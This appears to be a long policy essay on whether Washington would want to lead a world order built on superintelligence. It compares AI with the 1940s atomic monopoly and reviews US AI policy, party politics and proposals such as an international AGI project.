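In public, the two sides argued mostly about the great powers' veto in the Security Council. Baruch said in his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that the veto must not protect a country that broke its promises about atomic energy. Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a newspaper report from that June, quotes Gromyko as saying the veto should stay "in any circumstances". Acheson thought the argument was irrelevant because, if a great power seized the plants and started making bombs, other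 countries could punish it only by going to war, and they would not need the Security Council's permission to do that.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

A fairer offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

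### Bertrand Russell's case for an ultimatum

The United States could have tried to force the Soviet Union to accept international control if it would not agree. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 for his pacifist writing, began exploring this idea within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. In an essay published that August, he considered how the United States might set up a world government by force while it alone had the bomb. A note by the Russell Editorial Project calls this "an American putsch" and says it was his second choice, after a voluntary agreement among all nations.

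Russell expected other countries to get the bomb and eventually fight a war that could destroy civilization. He thought a treaty against atomic weapons would not help for long, because inspectors might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but nothing would stop them once a war began. The Spectator (1947) summarizes his conclusion that only a world government with a monopoly on the major weapons could prevent such a war. He thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to join one willingly, so the Americans would have to put pressure on it before it had its own bomb.

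Scholars disagree about how far Russell was prepared to go. Perkins (1994) argues that he wanted the United States to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control, hoping that the threat alone would be enough. But someone who heard one of his speeches remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. In a private letter of September 1945, recorded in a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (Blitz 2002) describes him as a "non-absolute pacifist", someone who opposes most wars but not all.

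An ultimatum would have been less drastic than an immediate attack, but Stalin could have refused it. Washington would then have had to attack or show that it had been bluffing.

### Why Washington did not try

Like Russell, several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government neither used force nor issued such an ultimatum.

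The United States had far fewer bombs than most people assumed. A January 1946 military plan counted on 196 bombs, but the country had about seven. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The numbers were so secret that even Truman did not know them, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. American planners also knew little about where the Soviet atomic facilities were. If the United States had attacked anyway, the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and millions of people would have died.

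The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Some officials thought starting a war would violate American principles, and many believed they could contain the Soviet Union with alliances and economic aid.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Washington might have considered an attack more seriously if it had known how quickly the Soviet programme was advancing. This complicates the case for having the United States and China watch each other's AI projects closely. Better information could prevent a war started by a false alarm, but it could also show a government that its lead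 was about to disappear, which might tempt it to attack.

### What four years of monopoly were worth

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They understood that the basic science was already widely known, while Groves put too much faith in secrecy and American industry. The Soviet Union, which also had help from spies, tested its first bomb four years and one month after the first American test.

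The bomb brought less diplomatic influence than some officials had hoped. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but he accepted a more cooperative approach in late 1945 after realizing that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The United States had more than 100 bombs by 1949, so its monopoly was most useful just as it ended. A country briefly ahead in AI might have the same problem.

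American leaders in this period wanted to lead the world. They helped to found the United Nations and the international financial system, and paid to rebuild Western Europe. But they led mostly through arrangements that other governments agreed to join, and they brought most of their troops home. They would not, however, share the bomb with Britain, or give it up until they were sure that nobody else could build one. A future government might therefore refuse to rule the world with superintelligence and still insist on keeping the best system for itself.

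### How much is AI like the atomic bomb?

American officials often compare AI to nuclear weapons. In 2025, the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons argues that such comparisons are steering AI policy off course, but finds them useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. The consequences of those decisions differ, because a missile does its damage at once, while a model does harm later, through people who misuse it. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models have been released for the public to use and improve.

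The atomic bomb also differed from AI in who owned it. The government paid for the bomb and controlled the factories that made it, so Congress could transfer the whole enterprise to a commission with little resistance from private owners. AI companies have their own investors, customers and data centres, and they sell a product that people use for ordinary work, whereas almost nobody in 1946 had a civilian use for plutonium.

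Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think the Apollo programme is a better model for developing AGI than the Manhattan Project. Each programme cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, while Apollo was a public, civilian programme whose technology spread to many industries. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful in many fields, so they think the country that applies it most widely will gain more than one that restricts access to it. They also fear that a secret project would make Americans distrust AI, much as the link with nuclear weapons made them distrust nuclear power.

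This argument is persuasive for AI that works like a capable employee, but less so for a system that could disable another country's armed forces, because no government would want such a system to spread through the economy. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union towards a single goal, so choosing it as the model would not by itself make China feel safer.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weaker because AI models can be copied. Baruch estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need up to 12 months to make a bomb, giving others some time to respond. A thief with enough chips could use stolen model weights at once. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but an international authority could not take over the world's supply without disrupting a large part of the economy. An American monopoly on superintelligence might therefore be much shorter than the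 four-year atomic monopoly.

But a monopoly on superintelligence might also be much more powerful while it lasted. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A superintelligence might also remove some of the practical obstacles that held Truman's government back, such as having too few weapons and known targets. The main restraints left would be the public's reluctance to fight and officials' principles, and the 1940s do not show whether those would have been enough on their own.

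## Why does American leadership appeal to policymakers?

Truman's officials wanted to lead the world after 1945, and American politicians of both parties now want the United States to lead it in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in June at which both parties supported keeping the lead. They agree much less about how to keep it. At a House hearing in July, they split over research funding and priorities, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

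People who want the United States to lead usually say it would keep China from building superintelligence first, let a democracy shape the technology, make Americans richer, or give developers time to be careful. Many believe all four, but these goals call for different policies and sometimes conflict.

### Getting there before China

The boldest official plan for beating China is the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It described AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most researchers use the term.

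The details were less like the Manhattan Project. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for defence orders, so factories would have to fill the programme's orders before commercial ones. The recommendation described a very large public-private partnership, and did not mention buying the companies or who would choose the AI's values.

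All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power.

The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, objected that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The report's summary says that China wants to dominate several industries, including AI, batteries, aviation and robotics, but a country can try to sell most of the world's AI without trying to build superintelligence. CNAS's later research on China's mixed approach to AGI supports this objection.

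Supporters of a race with China to superintelligence can answer that clear evidence of a Chinese crash programme might arrive too late to be useful. The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides, because Americans overestimated Germany's progress and then underestimated the Soviet Union's.

Officials made similar arguments throughout 2026. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks said they were worried that China was eroding the American lead. In November, Bessent appealed to the same fear when he argued for keeping the lead.

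Later that month, a report by congressional chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) described a more ordinary danger. American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The chairmen compared this to the spread of telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

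The report's first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". A secret national project would not provide that alternative, because a superintelligence in a guarded compound is no use to, say, a hospital in Ohio that wants a cheap model to run on its own computers. Fear of depending on Chinese software gives policymakers a reason to give good American models away, even though fear of a Chinese superintelligence is a reason to lock up the best ones.

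### Letting a democracy shape the technology

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that "the free world must prevail". Dictatorships have always ended, but he fears that one with superintelligence could last forever.

He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its mistakes. His argument does not depend on American values being better, and it is stronger than simple patriotism, but democracy mostly protects the people who live in it. If a president used superintelligence badly, Americans could vote for somebody else, but Brazilians could not, even though the decision might affect them just as much.

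In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI for military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer the benefits to competing with a stronger opponent.

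Aschenbrenner also wants to offer China a deal, but his would guarantee that the United States would not interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's coalition would use its position to promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably see as a plan to remove it from power. Beijing would therefore have more reason to accept Aschenbrenner's terms, if it believed the guarantee.

In his newsletter Nonzero, the writer Robert Wright asked in February 2026 whether American dominance would be good even if the United States achieved it safely. He accepted for the sake of argument that China's political system makes a Chinese victory especially worrying, but asked why an American victory wasn't worrying too. Trump had attacked Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Earlier presidents had invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq and bombed Serbia, all of which Wright counts as violations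 of the UN Charter. By his count, China had not launched a military assault on another country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He doubted that a visitor from another planet would obviously choose China as the country that would do more harm if it suddenly controlled the world.

Wright's comparison is too kind to China. Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese servicemen in a fight over a reef in 1988, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes violent Chinese action against Philippine ships in 2024. China was also much less able than the United States to fight far from home for most of this period, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. The American record is better evidence, because the United States had far more military power than any other country after 1991. It used that power to protect many countries and also to invade Iraq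 without the UN's permission. Democracy did not prevent the invasion, although voters later punished the party responsible.

"American values" can also mean whatever the current administration prefers. The government's AI plan includes ensuring that frontier AI protects free speech and American values. Trump has separately forbidden federal agencies to use models with "ideological biases or social agendas" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Americans disagree strongly about which models fit that description.

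### Prosperity and American exports

Most of the official language about dominance comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's introductory statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan begins by saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

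An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of everything a foreign customer would need, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The Commerce Department evaluates the proposals, and the government can help finance the ones it selects, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). A foreign ministry that bought a package would train its staff on American software and write its rules around American standards, so switching to a Chinese supplier later would be expensive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists stronger ties with allies and less reliance on adversaries' systems among the program's benefits.

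The June shutdown of Anthropic's two best models gave foreign customers reason to hesitate before relying on American AI, because a British hospital or a Japanese bank could not depend on a service that might disappear overnight. Customers who have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, by contrast, can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Washington would find it easier to persuade the world to use American AI if it promised not to exploit the resulting dependence for coercion, but that dependence is part of why leadership appeals to security officials.

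Exports also make a decisive lead less likely, because a government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop the sales the export programme promotes.

A country also may not have to be first to get rich from AI. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* says that growth and jobs ultimately come from using technology rather than having it. If so, American companies may be better off using cheap Chinese models than expensive American ones. A lead is still worth having because it brings profits to developers and chip makers and tax revenue to the government. But the economic case supports staying near the front and using AI widely, rather than doing whatever it takes to win a race to superintelligence.

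### Buying time for caution

A long lead would let developers slow down when a model looked dangerous. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls this "cash[ing] in" parts of the lead. He suggests the United States might delay an intelligence explosion by six months to study whether its AI was safe, or move much of its computing power from improving AI to aligning it. He thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could easily decide whether superintelligence went well.

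The safety argument is much stronger for the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants than for the recent average lead of seven months. A six-month delay would leave the United States eighteen months ahead of China in the first case and one month ahead in the second.

No company can use the US lead over other countries to pause training on its own, because its American competitors would take its customers. This is one of the better arguments for some government control of training, though an agreement among the developers might also work. Neither would require a single national project.

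OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his June executive order, also presents American leadership as good for safety. It says the United States is "particularly well positioned" to help shape global rules because it has classified intelligence, experts on dangerous weapons and secure computers. OpenAI wants tighter export controls and more American computing power, and calls leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy". It also wants democracies to agree on ways to measure how quickly AI is improving itself, since uncertainty about this could make everyone race harder.

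OpenAI writes that no single company should decide how fast AI develops, but its blueprint would leave each release decision to the developer. The Commerce Department would have to test the most capable models before the public could use them, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed a deadline, the company could release the model without waiting for the results. Officials would be better informed, but they could not use any of the American lead to slow development. OpenAI also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so it has an obvious interest in a safety strategy that consists partly of building more.

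The administration has used the US lead as a reason to go faster, and in September Trump gave it as his reason for resisting new guardrails. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once officials treat primacy as a matter of national security, they can describe any slowdown as dangerous. A longer lead might make them more relaxed, but if every month of it is valuable for security, they will always have a reason not to give one up.

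Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States could use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. He says Washington did this with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful nuclear power to countries that agreed not to build bombs, and that it is the only approach "that's been shown to work". But the United States failed to get an agreement while it had a nuclear monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and the two rivals drafted much of it together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The precedent supports an agreement between rivals at least as well as it supports American dominance.

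### What the public wants

Voters seem less eager to race than their representatives. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This doesn't show that they oppose American leadership, because someone who wants the United States to lead can still choose the rules, particularly if they think it is comfortably ahead. But it does suggest that most Americans would be willing to accept a smaller lead for the sake of caution.

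People abroad are unenthusiastic about American rules for AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median was 37% for the United States, ahead of China at 27% but well behind the European Union at 53%. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own government. Trusting a country to regulate AI differs from wanting it to have the best AI, but the result casts doubt on the expectation that the world would welcome American leadership because the alternative is Chinese. Many people would apparently prefer a third option, even though Europe has no company that matches the leading American ones.

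### Leading an industry and governing the world

The Action Plan's policies are mostly about permits, power stations, research and exports, but its language makes it easy to read as a vision of "a world controlled by all-knowing US technology", as Asia Times did. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, and winning the space race did not give Americans authority over any other country. Proposals for American leadership differ greatly in how much they would require of other countries.

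| Proposal | What the United States would lead | What other countries would be asked to do |
|---|---|---|
| *America's AI Action Plan* | The AI industry and its technical standards | Buy American systems and help to keep technology from adversaries |
| The commission's 2024 recommendation | The race to AGI | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Work on safety rules | Adopt compatible rules by agreement |
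| Amodei's coalition | An alliance with military superiority | Support the alliance in return for AI's benefits |
| Situational Awareness | Superintelligence itself | Accept limits on building it in return for benefits and non-interference |

Only the last two come close to a US-led world order, and neither is government policy. The officials mostly promise that American companies will have the best products and the most customers. In June, the White House credited the country's lead to its AI industry's talent and the absence of burdensome regulation, which does little to support a federal takeover. Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, likewise argued that the lead depends on smart policy rather than government control. Babin chairs the House science committee, so a national project might well need his support or that of his Democratic successor.

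With ordinary technology, leading an industry is very different from governing the world. American companies dominated personal computing for decades, but this did not give Washington authority over France. Superintelligence could make the difference much smaller, because the most capable AI might also be able to disarm other countries. The commission asked Congress to fund AI that surpassed the best human minds at everything, but its recommendation did not cover what the government should do with that AI after winning the race.

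## Why might Washington not want to lead a world order built on superintelligence?

Officials who want to win the AI race rarely explain what the United States should do with superintelligence afterwards. Many of them might not want to lead a world order built on it. The Trump administration has criticized the idea of dominating the world, rejected international control of AI and left most decisions about it to companies. But some of these reasons for reluctance are weaker than they sound, and a few would probably disappear if officials came to believe superintelligence was close.

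### What the National Security Strategy rejects

The Trump White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens by attacking the foreign policy elites who wanted "permanent American domination of the entire world" after the Cold War, which it calls "a fundamentally undesirable and impossible goal". It argues that those elites overestimated Americans' willingness to carry global burdens forever, and let allies pass the cost of their defence on to American taxpayers. It also compares the country's old role to that of Atlas, holding up the whole world order, and says the United States will no longer play it.

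In the same document, the administration seeks a great deal of power. It wants the world's strongest economy, most advanced technology and most lethal military, and it wants American standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward". It insists that the United States be preeminent in the Western Hemisphere, and it wants the countries that depend most on the United States to give American companies contracts without competition. It thinks every country should have to choose between "an American-led world of sovereign countries and free economies" and a parallel world under the influence of distant powers.

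These positions don't quite contradict each other. The administration objects mainly to paying for other countries' defence and trying to reform their governments, not to being stronger than they are. A president who thought this way might want the US to have the best AI in the world but refuse to use it to govern a country like Brazil.

The objection to domination might not hold once superintelligence exists, though. Policing the world after 1991 took soldiers, money and voters' patience. If AI systems and robots did the work, it would demand much less of Americans, and the White House could no longer call it impossible. The strategy also commits the United States to stopping any other country from becoming dominant. If the first country with superintelligence could dominate the rest, the surest way to stop China would be to build superintelligence first, which would put the United States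 in the position its own strategy rejects.

Outside experts interpreted the document differently. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Reflections on Trump's National Security Strategy* saw in it the president's deep scepticism of American hegemony, as well as the influence of "restrainers", who worry about overextending the country. Lissner's *The First MAGA National Security Strategy* warned that Washington might meddle in other countries' affairs to make the world less liberal. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) thought the strategy formally abandoned the American effort to turn other societies into liberal democracies. All three could be right, because a government can stop exporting democracy and still interfere abroad for other reasons. If so, Amodei's idea of a coalition that promotes democracy would appeal to this administration much less than selling American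 technology does.

Scholars call the two main positions in this debate restraint and deep engagement. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT and a leading advocate of restraint, argues that oceans and nuclear weapons already keep the United States safe, while its alliances are expensive, let rich countries neglect their own defence and give rivals a reason to arm. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth defend deep engagement, arguing that American alliances prevent wars and arms races, discourage allies from building nuclear weapons and give Washington influence over trade, at a price the country can afford. Superintelligence would weaken Posen's argument about cost but strengthen his argument about rivals, since China might attack before it lost its nuclear deterrent. It would also undermine deep engagement as its defenders describe it, because the strategy depends on allies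 choosing to cooperate, and a country that could disarm everyone else would no longer need allies.

The reluctance might outlast Trump. In a Brookings discussion of the strategy, Aslı Aydıntaşbaş said that Washington has lost much of its confidence in alliances, globalization and America's role as an "organizing power". She saw a revolt against elites across the political spectrum, so a Democratic president might share some of the administration's doubts.

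### Sovereignty and the Senate

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day the UN launched a modest dialogue, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a yearly meeting to discuss subjects such as safety and the needs of developing countries. Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on handling an AI disaster.

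The administration has not softened its position since. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who had joined the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like programme, made a similar case in June and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead of global rules (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

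Other governments had become much more interested in the subject by then. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that assembly, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The day after Trump spoke, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

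The administration is more flexible than these speeches suggest. That same week it made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Such a channel between two governments gives nobody authority over the United States, whereas an international body might one day order an American company to stop a training run. Washington has also proposed international control of a dangerous technology before, in the Baruch Plan, though on terms that let it keep its atomic bombs until the controls worked.

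American officials do not always respect other countries' sovereignty as much as their own. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said before a G20 meeting that the United States would press other members not to set up new organizations to oversee AI. A government can object to foreign rules and still try to influence the rules other countries adopt. Sovereignty is therefore a serious obstacle to an order in which the United States shares control, but a weak obstacle to one it controls alone.

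A shared order would probably need a treaty, and the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one. An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave Democrats 53 Senate seats after the November election. If all 100 senators voted, 67 would have to agree, so on that count a treaty would need at least 14 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out of it. In 1999 a treaty banning nuclear tests got only 48 votes.

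Presidents have ways around this rule. In 1972 Richard Nixon asked both houses for simple majorities to approve an agreement limiting Soviet and American missiles. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate, but Trump took the country out of it twice. A formal treaty is not much safer, since in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from a missile defence treaty that the Senate had approved thirty years earlier. Foreign governments would have to decide how much to give up for an American promise that might last only until the next president takes office.

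### A system that the other party would inherit

Trump's term ends in January 2029. If a national project built superintelligence in the middle of 2028, he would control it for about six months before the winner of the next election took over. Republicans were recently reminded that they can lose, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) describes a Congress ready to challenge Trump after two years of unified Republican control.

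Suppose a party assigns a score of 10 to its own president controlling superintelligence, −20 to the other party's president controlling it, and 0 to a system that strictly limits every president. If the party expects to hold the White House for a share p of the time, unlimited presidential control is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds. Republicans will have held the White House for 44 of the 76 years from January 1953 to January 2029, or 58%. The scores are invented, but a party that feared its opponents this much should prefer strict limits to a president who could rule the world with AI.

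Parties do not reliably think this far ahead. In 2013 Senate Democrats ended the minority's power to block most of a president's nominees. Republicans warned that Democrats would regret it, won the Senate the next year, and in 2017 extended the change to the Supreme Court. A governing party that does think ahead may instead decide not to hand over power, because it thinks giving superintelligence to its opponents would be a disaster.

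Divided government will make any plan harder to agree on. In September, Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the parties would probably not agree on federal AI regulation before early 2029, whoever won Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Other Democrats wanted a special committee with subpoena power, or federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, rejected an emergency moratorium and suggested that the president, congressional leaders and AI executives meet.

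Deadlock could keep Congress from paying for a national project, but AI companies would keep training models with their own money. The United States could end up with the world's most powerful AI inside its borders and no agreed policy on what to do with it.

### Distrust of government, and the companies' interests

Many Republicans would dislike a national project for the same reasons they dislike other large federal programmes. The national security strategy warns that government agencies have "fearsome powers" that officials must never abuse. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises Trump, opposes a new regulator because he thinks enough laws already apply to AI. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September, he replied that they could slow themselves down. Some of Trump's other allies suspected that the companies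 wanted rules that would lock in their dominance, according to Basu.

The Super Intelligence Force seems likely to leave much of the work to companies too. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Scott Kupor, the force's co-chair, thinks rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards rival government oversight because they carry serious consequences under securities law. But securities law mainly protects investors, and investors in a company close to superintelligence might want the company to go faster.

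AI companies have their own reasons to avoid a world order run from Washington. A national project might take away their most valuable product, and an attempt to dominate other countries would drive away customers. A German manufacturer would hesitate to run its factories on AI from a government that might use the same AI to disarm Germany. The companies still want some things that only governments can provide, such as permits for power stations, export controls on Chinese rivals and perhaps rules that bind their competitors. Their lobbying is therefore likely to push officials to support the American AI industry rather than take it over.

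This distrust might matter little in an emergency. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. George W. Bush at first resisted creating a department of homeland security, then signed a law that merged 22 agencies into one. The current administration has already made many exceptions to its dislike of big government. It has bought into dozens of companies, and its export-control letter took two frontier models offline in an evening.

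### Officials who do not expect superintelligence

Some policymakers have no view on a world order built on superintelligence because they do not expect superintelligence. In his May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall argued that many people in Washington did not know that AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He had worked at the Pentagon and talked to members of Congress and two administrations, but this was his impression, and he was trying to alarm his audience.

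Trump's remarks fit this view fairly well. In September 2026 he dismissed the latest safety warnings as talk of "things that won't happen", and told the UN that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". The industrial revolution made Britain rich and powerful, but did not let Britain give orders to every other government. An official who expects AI to be like that will think mostly about growth, exports and jobs. He or she will take leading the world in AI to mean having the best companies, and will not ask who would govern a superintelligence.

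Officials who came to believe in superintelligence would see much higher stakes, but they would not necessarily want to lead. Beall thought the United States had perhaps 1,000 days, and concluded that the race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived". He wanted a treaty with Beijing, and he wanted the government to prepare for nationalization in case AI threatened the constitutional order, an idea he knew his fellow libertarians would hate. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence just as soon but wants to race. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

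These people differ mainly in how far they trust the developers to control the AI, and the government to use it well.

| What an official believes | What the official would probably want |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence will not arrive soon | Strong companies, high exports and few rules |
| It will arrive soon, and its developers can control it | A lead over China, perhaps through a national project |
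| It will arrive soon, and nobody can control it | A halt, and a treaty with China |
| Its developers can control it, but a president might abuse it | Limits on the president, or authority shared with other countries |

An official might move from the first row to any of the others within weeks, for example after a frightening demonstration. A late change of mind would leave little time to act. A treaty needs inspectors, a national project needs secure buildings, and new limits on the president need an act of Congress that the president would probably veto, but the president can send a company a letter the same day. Officials who come to believe in superintelligence at the last moment may therefore have to rely on what the president can do alone, even if they would prefer something else.

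### The administration's factions

Trump's advisers disagree about how much to oversee AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, according to Curi. They support the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models, which have covered the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that oversight would slow development or reduce competition. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has to turn these views into a single policy.

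Departments are competing as well. Commerce controls exports and tests models, while Kratsios's office in the White House has few powers. One of Curi's sources called its staff "thinkers". A White House spokesperson dismissed the account of these tensions as "fake news", but several important decisions were unsettled at the beginning of September. Officials were still debating whether to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. They also had not replaced the Biden administration's rule on exporting advanced chips and models, so the government is a long way from a plan for governing superintelligence worldwide.

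Foreign governments can see that the administration is divided over AI's risks. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) reports that Bessent led talks with China about AI safety while Trump played down the risks. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether a promise from Bessent would bind the president.

However, the factions disagree mostly about how fast to develop AI and how much to check it along the way. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win, and Curi describes no group that wants to give up the American lead or share control of AI with other countries. Trump can also overrule his advisers, and in June the Commerce Department acted without waiting for other agencies. These divisions make Washington less likely to prepare carefully for an American world order, but they would not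 prevent it from improvising one.

### Three things Washington might refuse

People who predict that Washington would not want to lead could mean that it would refuse to run a national project, refuse to dominate other states, or refuse to share authority with them. A government could easily do one of these and refuse the others. For example, it could leave AI to private companies and still use their models to coerce other countries.

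The best-supported reason is Washington's refusal to share authority. Officials have repeated this refusal for more than a year, and the Senate would make it hard for a later president to reverse. The refusal to dominate is also official policy, but the administration wants military and technological superiority that might allow it to dominate anyway. Opposition to a national project looks easiest to overcome, because it depends largely on the companies' interests, a general dislike of federal programmes and the belief that superintelligence is not close.

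A crisis that removed only this opposition would produce a national project in which no other country had a say. Other countries would then have to rely on an American promise not to dominate anyone, which a later president could break. For other governments to believe its strategy's rejection of domination, Washington would have to reconsider the refusal it has repeated most often and give them some real control over the system.

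## Would a US-led coalition be safer, and would Washington accept it?

Other governments would find it easier to believe an American promise not to dominate them if they held some of the controls. The most detailed plan for this is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought. It proposes that nine countries build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, together under American leadership. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites. He expects to be wrong about many of the details, but wants a plan to exist in case a crisis suddenly makes leaders look for one.

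### Who would control what

The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill hopes leaving it out will make China more willing to join later.

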